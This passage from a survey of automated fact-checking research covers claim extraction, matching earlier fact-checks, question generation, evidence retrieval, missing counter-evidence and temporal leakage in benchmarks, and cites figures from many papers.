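*DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports that many posts in the training and test sets were very similar in meaning. The paper's system used this as a shortcut, looking for a similar training post and reusing that post's claim when it found one. The system came first in seven of the 13 languages with training examples. In Thai it scored 0.59, and the runner-up scored 0.32. In the seven languages without training examples, where it had no stored claims in the same language, it finished between third and fifth. Some of its success probably came from recognising posts rather than from rewriting them well.

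### Splitting a long text into statements

A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of assertions, some right and some wrong, so a single verdict on the whole answer would be of little use. FActScore, a 2023 method designed for biographies, splits a text into short statements with one piece of information each and calculates how many a source supports. SAFE, a 2024 method, applies FActScore's splitting instructions, almost unchanged, to other kinds of text.

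Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, examined the statements that these methods produce and found many that nobody could check or would want to:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Unresolved pronoun | "His notable film credits include The Game." |
| Personal experience | "My grandpa assembled a TV." |
| Too vague | "All My Sons has key themes." |
| Trivial | "3.2 is a number." |
| Overlap | "Longwood House is a place", followed by three more statements about what kind of place it is |

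These faults waste effort and also distort the final score. If the score is the share of statements that evidence supports, a text gains marks for trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number" and loses them for statements nobody can check, such as one about somebody's grandfather's television.

Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, tells the language model to extract only verifiable statements and shows it the neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace "his" with a name. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The researchers had asked them to choose the list with less unverifiable content, so the result shows that VeriScore met its aim of reducing such content, but not whether it left out anything important. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, chose VeriScore to split answers into statements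 because FActScore still often gave them unresolved pronouns and comments about the answer itself.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured omissions. Their extractor, Claimify, uses a language model to process a text sentence by sentence. It removes anything unverifiable, then looks for ambiguity, then splits what is left into statements. The second stage is unusual. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. If the surrounding text says that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, Claimify picks the second reading. If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

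Metropolitansky and Larson ran several methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Human annotators had marked which sentences contained a factual claim, and 63% did. In the table, precision and recall measure how well each method found those sentences.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Extracted statements that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
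| VeriScore | 98.2% | 67.8% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 64.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |

SAFE extracted something from nearly every sentence, whether or not the sentence made a factual claim. VeriScore rarely extracted anything from sentences without factual claims, but it skipped almost a third of the sentences that had them. Claimify best balanced these two kinds of error, though it still missed about one in eight individual pieces of checkable information. Claimify's developers also designed the test, which used only chatbot answers.

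Missing context was a problem for every method. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric cars in which John Smith supports government regulations. A checker might call the extracted statement "John Smith supports government regulations" false after finding him opposing regulation in healthcare, even though the statement seems clear. To measure such errors, they searched for evidence on each statement twice, with and without the fullest possible context. For about a fifth of the statements from each method, the missing context either changed the verdict or led to evidence that did not support the full version. Claimify did only slightly better than the others.

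It is also unclear how far to split a sentence. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two statements, but one could also extract "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson did not score how finely sentences were split, partly because earlier studies had not found that smaller statements consistently improve the final verdict.

Some developers worry more about errors introduced by rewriting. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes an extractor instructed to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong or contradict each other. Otherwise the language model might correct a mistake, and the checker would then approve a sentence that wasn't in the original text. However, an exact copy of a sentence beginning with "his" doesn't identify the man. The extractor also returns at most ten claims per answer, so some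 claims in a long answer may go unchecked.

### Recognising claims that someone has already checked

The easiest way to check a claim is to find an existing fact-check of it. Claim matching takes a new claim and returns a list of earlier fact-checks, with the most similar first. A correct match makes the other three steps unnecessary, because the earlier article already covers the questions, the evidence and the verdict. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga add that a quick verdict can limit how far a claim spreads.

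Normalisation helps here, since two posts that share few words may reduce to the same claim. Large archives also help. MultiClaim, a collection that Sundriyal and colleagues reused for the 2025 task, holds 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages and 31,000 links to the posts they concern.

People could not match statements to earlier fact-checks by hand on a large scale. For *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), researchers wanted to link the sentences of seven political debates to earlier PolitiFact checks. With 5,054 sentences and 16,636 checked claims, there were about 84 million pairs, so they had to discard most of the sentences before they could start. Even so, matching has attracted less interest than other tasks. *Overview of the CLEF–2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021) records five teams in the matching task, compared with 15 for check-worthiness and 25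 for fake news.

Matching statements to earlier fact-checks doesn't help with new claims, and it can also fail with repeated ones. If a British finance minister said today that real household disposable income is rising, a program would find Channel 4's check of George Osborne, a perfect match in wording. But that verdict would be no use, because it depended on the figures for 2012 and 2013. A matching system has to compare dates and places as well as words, and someone has to decide whether the old verdict still applies.

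### Do people agree on what is worth checking?

Ranking claims by importance involves a value judgement. Li and colleagues note that ideas of what is important or harmful differ between institutions, regions and cultures, and change as events develop. The data scientist at Full Fact who refused to automate this choice had a similar reason.

The best evidence of disagreement comes from *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019), which compares how nine American and British news and fact-checking outlets covered four debates in the 2016 US campaign. The transcripts had 5,415 sentences.

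| Outlets that selected the sentence | Sentences |
|---|---|
| At least one | 880 |
| At least two | 388 |
| At least three | 197 |
| At least five | 57 |
| All nine | 1 |

More than half of the 880 sentences interested only one outlet, but these figures probably overstate the disagreement. The outlets followed their own editorial lines and did not try to cover everything, so an outlet that skipped a sentence had not necessarily judged it unimportant. It may have run out of time or known that a rival was already working on it.

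The outlets also agreed on much of what to leave out, since none of them selected the other 4,535 sentences, or 84% of the total. In *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers*, three people independently judged each sentence from a set of debates, and the researchers dropped a sentence only if all three thought it not worth checking. This removed 4,354 of the 5,054 sentences. Some of this agreement is easy because debates are full of greetings and slogans. Still, it means that a program could discard most of a transcript without deciding any cases that people dispute, and leave people to judge the remaining 700 sentences.

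Another reply is to ask only whether a statement is checkable, which looks like a more objective question. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators needed practice even for this. In the first practice round, their agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After two rounds in which they discussed their differences, alpha rose to 0.72, and it was 0.86 for the labels they felt confident about. So people answer the question fairly consistently once they share a set of rules, although there were only three annotators and one was an author of the paper. Checkability also doesn't determine which statements are worth checking, since "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant" may be checkable but is too trivial for an editor to assign.

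The 2018 CheckThat! organisers accepted that choosing which statements to check was subjective, and asked for systems that would copy the choices of one outlet, FactCheck.org. This makes clear whose judgement a program is following, and an organisation could train a program on its own past choices. The approach works less well when others reuse one outlet's choices. For the Arabic version of the task, Atanasova and colleagues hired translators for the American transcripts and kept FactCheck.org's selections, so the Arabic systems were still learning what an American organisation had found worth disputing in an American election.

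## Turning a statement into questions

The simplest way to look for evidence is to type the claim into a search engine. This works well if one page covers the whole claim, but often no single page does. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the made-up example "The founder of Acme was born in France." Proving it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, and a checker wouldn't know to look for it before learning where Mira was born.

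Real claims cause the same trouble. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) used whole claims to search the web for one useful passage, and the results were poor for most of them. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) examined 20 claims by hand. Google searches using the claim and some machine-written questions found useful evidence for nine of them. Searches using questions written by people would have found it for 16. Those people had already read a finished fact-check, though, so a checker starting from nothing would probably do less well.

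Questions may also correct a bias in search results. Searching for a claim as a full sentence is likely to favour pages that repeat it. In the talk *Fact Checking as a Conversation* (2022), Vlachos argued that asking about different parts of a claim makes it easier to find evidence against it.

### What a good question adds

A good question supplies a detail the claim leaves out, often a date. Fan and colleagues told their question writers to ask for California's population in 2000, not just its population, because a statistic without a year can't be checked. The missing detail can also be a place. A presidential candidate in Nigeria said, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women," but the sentence could be about any large country.

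Other claims need a definition. To check whether Shakira is Canadian, a fact-checker has to decide whether to ask about her citizenship or where she lives. Questions about what a claim implies are the hardest to write. AVeriTeC's guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", which suggests that voters like her. The important question is whether anyone has ever stood against her, but nothing in the sentence prompts it.

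Software can fill some of these gaps before it searches. In *PASS-FC* (2025), a language model replaces vague references with names, adds a short description of each person or organisation, and specifies the time the claim refers to. If neither the claim nor its context mentions a time, the model writes "Now". If it did this for George Osborne's remark that household income "is rising", a search run today would cover the wrong decade.

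### Open questions and yes/no questions

Researchers disagree about what form the questions should take. Fan and colleagues discouraged questions with yes/no answers, while Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, asked only for those. Both groups' annotators worked on a 2018 television advertisement claiming that Andy Barr, a congressman from Kentucky, had taken $36,550 from payday lenders and would let them take advantage of American troops.

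| Open questions (Fan and colleagues) | Yes/no questions (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| What are payday lenders? | Has Barr received $36,550 from payday lenders? |
| What's the maximum amount you can get from payday lenders? | Did Barr vote for legislation that would weaken restrictions for payday lenders? |
| What percentage of US troops use a payday lender? | Are there any protections for service members using payday lending services? |
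| | Has Barr's voting record directly affected protection for veterans against payday lenders? |

The open questions provide background, but someone who knew all three answers still couldn't judge the advertisement. The answers to the yes/no questions would bring them much closer to a verdict. Chen and colleagues picked this example to show the strengths of their own approach, but they also compared the two kinds of questions on 42 claims. Five people rated how useful each set would be for reaching a verdict, and the yes/no sets averaged 3.60 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for the open sets.

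The two groups' instructions differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that yes/no questions are better in themselves. An open question can be just as pointed, for example "How much has Barr received from payday lenders?" If the advertisement had the figure slightly wrong, the answer to this question would also give the true figure, whereas the answer to the yes/no version would only be "no".

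Yes/no answers are easier to combine, however. Chen and colleagues tried a very simple method on 50 claims, converting the share of "yes" answers into one of PolitiFact's six ratings. On average, the result was about one rating away from PolitiFact's own, compared with 1.7 for random guesses. The method fails when one question matters much more than the others, because it weights them all equally.

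### QABriefs: helping people check claims

Fan and colleagues proposed helping human checkers, rather than replacing them, by giving them a short "brief" of questions and answers about a claim. They built a collection called QABriefs to train a program to write these briefs. Crowdworkers (paid online workers) read a claim and the article in which a professional had checked it, then wrote questions to reconstruct what the professional had done.

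Each question had to be at least five words long and make sense by itself, so "Why did he do that?" was not allowed. Questions about the same claim could not share more than five words. A second group of workers rejected questions that only rephrased the claim or asked what evidence there was for it, and others added missing names and years. Workers then looked for answers with a search engine that left out fact-checking sites. If one worker reported no answer, another tried again. The collection has 6,897 claims and 21,168 questions, about three per claim.

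To test whether briefs helped, Fan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 500 claims as true, false or in between. Some workers had only a search bar, and others also had a brief. The researchers also ran a smaller version with graduate student volunteers and 100 claims.

| | Crowdworkers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with question-and-answer briefs | 10% higher | 4% higher |
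| Change in time | From 8.8 minutes to about 7 | About 20% less |

Crowdworkers were no more accurate with a Wikipedia passage than with the search bar alone, so the benefit of the briefs did not come simply from having something to read. Briefs written by people worked better than those written by the program, but this may be partly because the people who wrote the questions had read professional fact-checkers' articles.

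Briefs also made people overconfident. About 45% of crowdworkers who received a human-written brief never used the search bar, and those who skipped it were less accurate. Fan and colleagues did not test professionals or claim that briefs would help them. Professionals investigate alternative readings of a claim and can spend a day on it, so saving two minutes would hardly matter.

### ClaimDecomp: what a claim says and what it implies

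For their collection ClaimDecomp, Chen and colleagues took 1,200 complicated political claims from PolitiFact, leaving out any with three verbs or fewer. They hired eight freelancers with a background in literature or politics. Two of them read each claim together with PolitiFact's summary of its reasoning, and wrote yes/no questions that the summary answered. The freelancers wrote 6,555 questions in total. About 18% of one person's questions had no equivalent in the other's set, so the two mostly agreed on what to ask.

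The researchers then sorted a sample of the questions into literal questions, which anyone could write from the claim, and implied questions, which require outside knowledge. On average, each claim had about two literal questions and one implied question. There were four kinds of implied question.

| Knowledge needed | Share | What the claim says | Implied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | 38.8% | The stock market crashed when Obama was elected | Did Obama cause the crash? |
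| The wider context | 37.6% | With postal voting, thousands of people sign ballots "all over the place" | Is fraud more likely with postal ballots? |
| The speaker's meaning | 16.5% | Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before an order on electric federal vehicles | Was this insider trading? |
| Statistics | 7.1% | No other country has as many gun deaths as the United States | Does it also have the highest rate? |

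Chen and colleagues trained T5, a language model of the time, to write the questions, and one of the researchers checked by hand how many of the annotators' questions it had covered. It covered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. With PolitiFact's summary as additional input, it covered 95% and 50%. A current model contains far more political knowledge and would probably produce more of the implied questions without the summary. But some implied questions depend on facts that come up only during research, and Chen and colleagues concluded that a system should alternate between asking questions and searching.

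They also tested whether the questions helped find evidence. The task was to pick out the paragraphs of a PolitiFact article that supported or refuted the claim. The best matching program had an F1 of 0.37 when given the claim itself, 0.45 with the model's questions and 0.60 with the annotators' questions. With an ordinary keyword search, the model's questions did slightly worse than the claim. The annotators' questions had an unfair advantage in both cases because they came from a summary in the same article.

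### Questions written with hindsight

Ousidhoum, Yuan and Vlachos (2022), in *Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking*, pointed out that some questions in QABriefs rely on information missing from the claim. In 2018 Senator Marco Rubio claimed that the elections department in Broward, a county in Florida, had a history of breaking the law. One of the reference questions for this claim was "How will Rubio oversee that the election is done correctly?" The claim doesn't mention Rubio overseeing anything, but the annotator had read the fact-check and assumed that everyone else had too. A program trained on such questions learns to refer to information it isn't given. Schlichtkrull and colleagues later wrote that many QABriefs questions could not be written from the claim alone, though neither group counted them.

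Ousidhoum and colleagues' own program, Varifocal, uses only information that a checker has at the start. It writes questions about phrases from the claim, the speaker and the date. It produces far too many questions, so a second program removes the duplicates and ranks the rest. Three researchers who had not worked on the project rated questions for 25 claims without knowing the source of each question. They gave Varifocal's questions 2.33 out of 3 for informativeness, compared with 1.72 for the human-written reference questions.

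This probably overstates how good the program was. The raters agreed only weakly about informativeness, and the guidelines treated unclear or irrelevant questions as uninformative, which lowered the ratings of reference questions that mentioned outside events. One of Varifocal's top-rated questions was "Did the Broward elections department violate the law?" It is relevant and clear, but it does little more than restate Rubio's claim as a question, so Fan and colleagues' rules would have excluded it.

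### AVeriTeC: checking that the answers are enough

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC partly to fix these problems. It has 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked, with an average of 2.60 questions per claim in its largest part. They started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and removed duplicates, pages that would not open, opinions, predictions and claims that depended on pictures or video. The annotators were not journalists, and no annotator saw the same claim twice. The work had five phases:

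1. An annotator found the claim in the article and added any context it needed. "We have 21 million unemployed" became a claim about Nigeria. The annotator also recorded the speaker, publisher, date and location.
2. A second annotator read the article, wrote questions, found answers online and chose a verdict. The search tool was set to show only pages from before the claim, to avoid temporal leakage.
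3. A third annotator, who could not see the article, read the claim with its questions and answers, chose a verdict and explained it.
4. If the two verdicts differed, another annotator improved the questions and answers.
5. Someone new repeated the blind check. If the verdicts still differed, the researchers dropped the claim.

About a quarter of the claims in the finished collection needed the last two phases. The blind check matters because a person who has read the article can easily overestimate what the answers prove. Neither earlier collection included this test.

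AVeriTeC's rules on wording resemble those for QABriefs, but they allow yes/no questions and let a question build on an earlier answer. To check the top speed of Japan's fastest train, an annotator would first ask which train that is. Annotators also had to ask about things that seemed obvious to them, since an American and a European take different facts for granted. Some questions are about the claim's origin, such as whether it first appeared on a satirical website.

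The guidelines also show how to question a claim that nobody has denied. One example is the claim that India's central bank had banned 2,000-rupee notes. The annotator first asked how the bank announces changes to the currency, learned that it posts them on its website, and then asked whether the site had any such announcement. Finding nothing there is much stronger evidence against the claim than finding nothing in a general web search.

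These steps only partly correct for hindsight. The first phase makes the claim understandable, and the blind check shows that the answers are sufficient, but the person who writes the questions has still read the article and knows which line of enquiry worked. AVeriTeC therefore shows what a good set of questions looks like at the end of a fact-check, and a good checker might ask different ones at the beginning.

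### Why good questions can score badly

To score a system's questions, Schlichtkrull and colleagues compare them with the annotators' using METEOR, the measure of similar wording that CheckThat! uses for normalised claims. An algorithm pairs the two lists so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and no question appears in more than one pair:

question score = total METEOR score of the pairs / number of reference questions

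Suppose the annotators wrote three questions, and a system asks two, which match two of theirs with scores of 0.6 and 0.3. Its question score is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 3, or 0.30. Extra questions don't lower the score, up to a limit of ten. But a question that doesn't match any of the annotators' questions adds little or nothing, even if its answer would settle the claim, so a system that asks it in place of one of theirs gets a lower score.

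People also ask different questions about the same claim. When two annotators worked on a claim about drinking in South Africa, one asked where the country ranked in alcohol consumption and the other asked how much the average person drank. Either question could be a valid way to check the claim. Across 100 claims that two different annotators had each questioned, the average score was only 0.28. ChatGPT scored 0.29 in 2023, without access to a search engine.

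By 2026 several systems scored far higher. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, report 0.44 for an earlier system, HerO, and about 0.46 for their own, ProFact. ProFact could write five questions per claim, which gave it more chances of a match, and its developers had trained it to raise this score, so these figures do not mean that the systems ask better questions than people.

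The measure is also easy to exploit. The system in *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) could often reach a verdict with fewer than five questions, so Malon had it reword them and look for new answers until it had five. In a test on 200 claims, its verdict accuracy barely changed, from 74.5% to 75%. But its AVeriTeC score, which counts a correct verdict only if the questions and answers match the reference well enough, rose from 0.225 to 0.495.

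Chen and colleagues avoided automatic scoring because small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Whether "all students" in Georgia must attend failing schools is a different question from whether "students" must, yet the two scored 95% similar on a standard measure. *Ev2R* (2024) partly solves this by breaking both the evidence and the reference into single facts and checking whether each supports the facts in the other. This handles rewording better, but it can still give a lower score to correct evidence that differs from the reference.

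A more radical option is to do without the reference list. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a language model judges whether a document can answer each question, whether the question covers only one part of the claim, and whether the answer is correct. Both questions about South Africa could pass. The scoring also doesn't penalize the system for an honest "I don't know". But the method needs a document to judge against, so it can't credit a good question whose answer nobody has found yet.

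### Asking again after reading the results

Most of the early programs wrote all their questions before searching. AVeriTeC's baseline did this by imitating the questions attached to the ten most similar claims in the collection. After searching, it wrote new questions to fit the sentences it had found, so the questions in its final answer had not guided the search.

Malon's system asks one question at a time, which is closer to how a person works. After each question, it searches Google, picks the most promising result and writes an answer. GPT-4o then reads the claim with all the questions and answers so far, and either asks about what is missing or decides whether the claim is true or false. This gave the correct verdict for 150 of the 200 test claims (75%), compared with 141 (70.5%) when GPT-4o wrote all the questions at once.

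Similar loops are now common. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes DEFAME, a system that plans its searches, reads the results and updates a written record before giving a verdict. AgentFact, from *RW-Post* (2026), starts with a list of statements to verify and a list of things to search for. It can also search for images, and it repeats the process if its confidence is low.

ProFact writes its questions at the start but can search several times for each answer. Yang and colleagues trained one model to do all the steps, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for questions and answers that resembled the annotators'. When they rewarded only the verdicts, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. This suggests that learning to ask better questions improves verdicts, though much of the difference may come from better answers, because they removed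 the rewards for questions and answers together.

Other tests of repeated searching have had mixed results. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested an agent that could request a second search if it was unsure. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims, but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 claims about climate change. The second search also returned eight passages instead of three, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra passages.

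Pavlíček and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They checked 293 claims, from AVeriTeC and two collections built on Wikipedia, using a fairly small open model. The simplest method searched once, with the claim as the query. The others were:

- a model that reads the results and asks for any missing fact
- a list of up to three questions, each with a possible follow-up
- a chain of questions, in which the system must confirm that Mira founded Acme before it asks where Mira was born
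- an agent that chooses its own searches.

These methods used the model two to nine times as often as the single search but were not consistently more accurate. This was unsurprising in the first tests, because the collections of evidence were so small that one search nearly always found everything. But when the researchers switched to about 20 million Wikipedia passages and full archives of web pages, the accuracy of the single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the other methods made up the loss.

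These results don't necessarily contradict Malon's. He used a much larger model and the live web, and all his claims were real. Many Wikipedia-based claims, by contrast, closely follow a single sentence that one search can find. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same pattern, in which a search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on Wikipedia-based ones. They did not test whether a stronger model would make better use of the extra questions.

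A system can also stop asking new questions too early. Once Malon's system treats the verdict as clear, it only rewords its earlier questions and looks for new answers to them. With Osborne's sentence, the answer to a first question about 2012 could seem to settle the verdict, and rewording that question would not produce one about the latest four quarters.

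## Finding the evidence

Once a system has its questions, it must find documents that answer them, a step known as evidence retrieval. This usually takes several stages, because the methods that compare two texts most carefully are too slow to run on a large collection. A fast search picks out a hundred or so candidates, and a slower method ranks them.

### From a query to a passage

Sager, Kamaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Retrieval at CheckThat! 2025*, built a typical system for a contest in which social media posts referred to scientific papers without naming them. For each post, the system had to find the right paper among 7,718 titles and abstracts:

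1. It used the post as the query.
2. A search for shared words returned 30 candidates.
3. A search for similar meaning returned 100.
4. A language model read the post alongside each candidate, scored the pair and returned the five best papers.

The word search used BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still common. It gives a document points for each word of the query that the document contains:

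points for one word = rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. Rarity is higher for words that appear in fewer documents. In a document of average length, a word that appears once adds its rarity score, and a word that appears ten times adds only 2.2 times as much. In a document twice as long, a single appearance adds 0.7 times the rarity score.

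BM25 scores a document only on the query words it contains, so it fails when a post and its source use different vocabulary. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* gives the example "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". The scientific abstract that supports this post shares no words with it, and the system returned an unrelated paper about sea-surface temperature. The same problem can occur with formal claims, for instance if the claim uses "inhibits" and the abstract uses "suppresses".

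Searching by meaning is meant to solve this. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a dense vector, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system then compares the vectors a and b of the post and the document:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A post about disappearing ice caps can therefore match a paper on cryosphere loss. Word matching is still useful. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes BM25 as a robust first search for queries that contain names, numbers or technical terms.

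The contest scored systems by mean reciprocal rank. A system gets 1 for a post if it ranks the right paper first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and 0 if the paper ranks lower. Sager and colleagues' word search averaged 0.51, their search by meaning 0.57 and the whole system 0.66. Reranking, the last stage, can't recover a paper that the earlier searches missed, and the search by meaning left the right paper out of its 100 candidates for 11% of posts.

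The contest became harder in 2026, with 10,000 papers and posts in English, German and French. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.76. The system translated the German and French posts into English, reranked 100 candidate papers, and used a language model to choose from the top ten the paper that best supported the post. Better models have reduced the vocabulary problem, even across languages. But in this contest every post has a matching paper in the collection. Someone checking a false claim needs a document that contradicts it, and there may not be one.

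Web pages are longer than abstracts, so systems also have to pick passages. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, cut each page into pieces of 2,048 characters, take the 20 closest to the claim and keep seven. To avoid keeping seven versions of the same story, they choose the seven one at a time, using a score that rises with similarity to the claim and falls with similarity to pieces already chosen. Some earlier systems read only the short snippets in search results. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that opens the full pages instead, because snippets often leave out necessary context.

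### Numbers and pictures

Evidence about a statistic is often in a table, and a system has to do more than find the table. To check George Osborne's claim about household income, it would have to find the right series, pick the right quarters and compare them, none of which a text search does. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, describes an agent that can write and run code for claims that a calculation would settle, but the agent still needs the right figures.

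For pictures, systems use reverse image search, which returns web pages that contain similar images. This can reveal that a photograph said to show a recent protest is several years old. Ullrich and Drchal's system sends each picture to Google Lens, which returns up to 30 pages. The system reads their text, estimates when each page appeared, discards any that appeared after the claim, and keeps up to nine.

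The image search costs about $0.003 per picture, and the language model that reads the results costs $0.013 per claim. The system came third in a 2026 contest on claims with images. It reached a correct verdict with adequate evidence for 35% of claims, compared with 55% for the winner. Google Lens often found nothing for older claims or graphic images. Many of the pages it found were on Facebook and Instagram, which block automated reading, so the system had to discard them. Ullrich and Drchal did not run the system without image search, so it is unclear how much the search helped.

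### When nobody has published the answer

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) argued that most tests of automated fact-checking assumed that evidence exists. For example, one collection of test claims built on Wikipedia includes "Telemundo is an English-language television network", which a system can refute by finding a page that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network.

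They contrasted it with a claim that PolitiFact had checked, "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". If this had been true, reporters would probably have covered it. Because it was false, nobody had a reason to write that the vaccine would not kill sharks, so there was no direct evidence against it. Fact-checkers refuted it by finding out why people believed it. People had wrongly assumed that COVID-19 vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

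The fact about squalene refutes the claim only if squalene was the reason for it. If the claimant had meant that laboratories were testing vaccines on sharks, a list of ingredients would not refute the claim. Fact-checkers therefore need what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's reason for the claim. A system that searches with only the claim's words can't get this guarantee. A page about vaccine ingredients may not mention sharks, and the system could identify it as relevant only if it already had information about where the claim came from.

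To see how common this problem is, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checks of 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25, including some that depended on images or scam websites, and sorted the rest by how the fact-checkers had refuted them.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Needs a source guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the reasoning behind it was wrong | 35 | Yes |
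| Tracing it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 | Yes |
| Finding evidence that directly contradicts it | 20 | No |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | No |
| Relying on experts | 1 | No |

About two-thirds of the claims needed a source guarantee, and direct evidence was enough for only 27%. It isn't possible to tell from a claim's wording which kind it is. For example, no comparable statistics existed for checking the claim that "90% of rural women and 55% of all women are illiterate ...". The fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to a ten-year-old document from the American aid agency USAID.

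This is a small sample from two American websites, and some fact-checks used several methods at once. But the gap is large enough that a bigger sample would probably show the same pattern for false claims. The gap is weak evidence about true claims, which are more likely to have pages that support them.

The criticism applies most strongly to systems that search using only the claim's text. AVeriTeC records who made each claim, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that suitable questions can recover the claimant's reasons. A current language model may also contain information about squalene and search for it. Confirming that squalene was the claimant's reason would still require finding the original post or an article that explains the reason.

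### Evidence from after the claim

Once fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, anyone who searches for the claim will find evidence that was missing before. A system tested on old claims can therefore do well by copying the fact-checkers' verdicts. This is one form of temporal leakage, in which a system uses evidence published after the claim.

Glockner and colleagues measured leaked evidence in MultiFC, a large collection of real claims with search results attached. Using a program that checked web addresses and wording, they found that at least 70% of the 16,244 false or misleading claims came with a result that was from a fact-checking site or discussed the verdict. They then read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks in 32, so the true share is probably between 75% and 80%.

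The leaks had a large effect on scores. A program given only the search results, without the claim, correctly predicted PolitiFact's rating for 59% of claims with detected leaks and 23% of the others. Glockner and colleagues also surveyed 16 collections and found none that combined real false claims with evidence that was both sufficient for a verdict and free of leaks.

Later collections restrict the dates of the evidence. AVeriTeC did this with its search tool, and its annotators also could not cite the fact-check itself. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe this protection as approximate. Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and annotators who couldn't date a claim used the date of the fact-check, which may be days later. In one part of the collection, about 6% of answers came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the claim first. QuanTemp++,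 a collection of numerical claims described in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), blocks more than 150 fact-checking sites and adds Google's "before:" filter to every search.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested how well these precautions worked. They found reliable dates for 2,232 pieces of AVeriTeC evidence, and 19% of these were later than the claim. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged 78.2% of claims correctly when given only evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% when given all the evidence.

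Much of this difference came from a lack of evidence rather than from hindsight. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan had no evidence that they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the restricted test. For the rest, the later evidence added 3.1 points, which they treat as the most that hindsight could explain. In QuanTemp++, only 4% of the evidence was later than the claim, and this later evidence made almost no difference.

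Date filters can work much worse than this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran date-restricted searches for 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. They fetched about 100 pages per question and had a language model look for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page from Google gave away something important, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo leaked even more. They found four causes:

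- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article had a link to news from December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, so a reader could conclude that there hadn't been one.

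A fact-checking system that reads ten pages per claim would encounter fewer leaks than one that reads a hundred, but the leaks would have the same causes. Even the order of search results can leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, favoured material that became relevant only after the Hamas attack in 2023. El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing systems on saved copies of the web instead.

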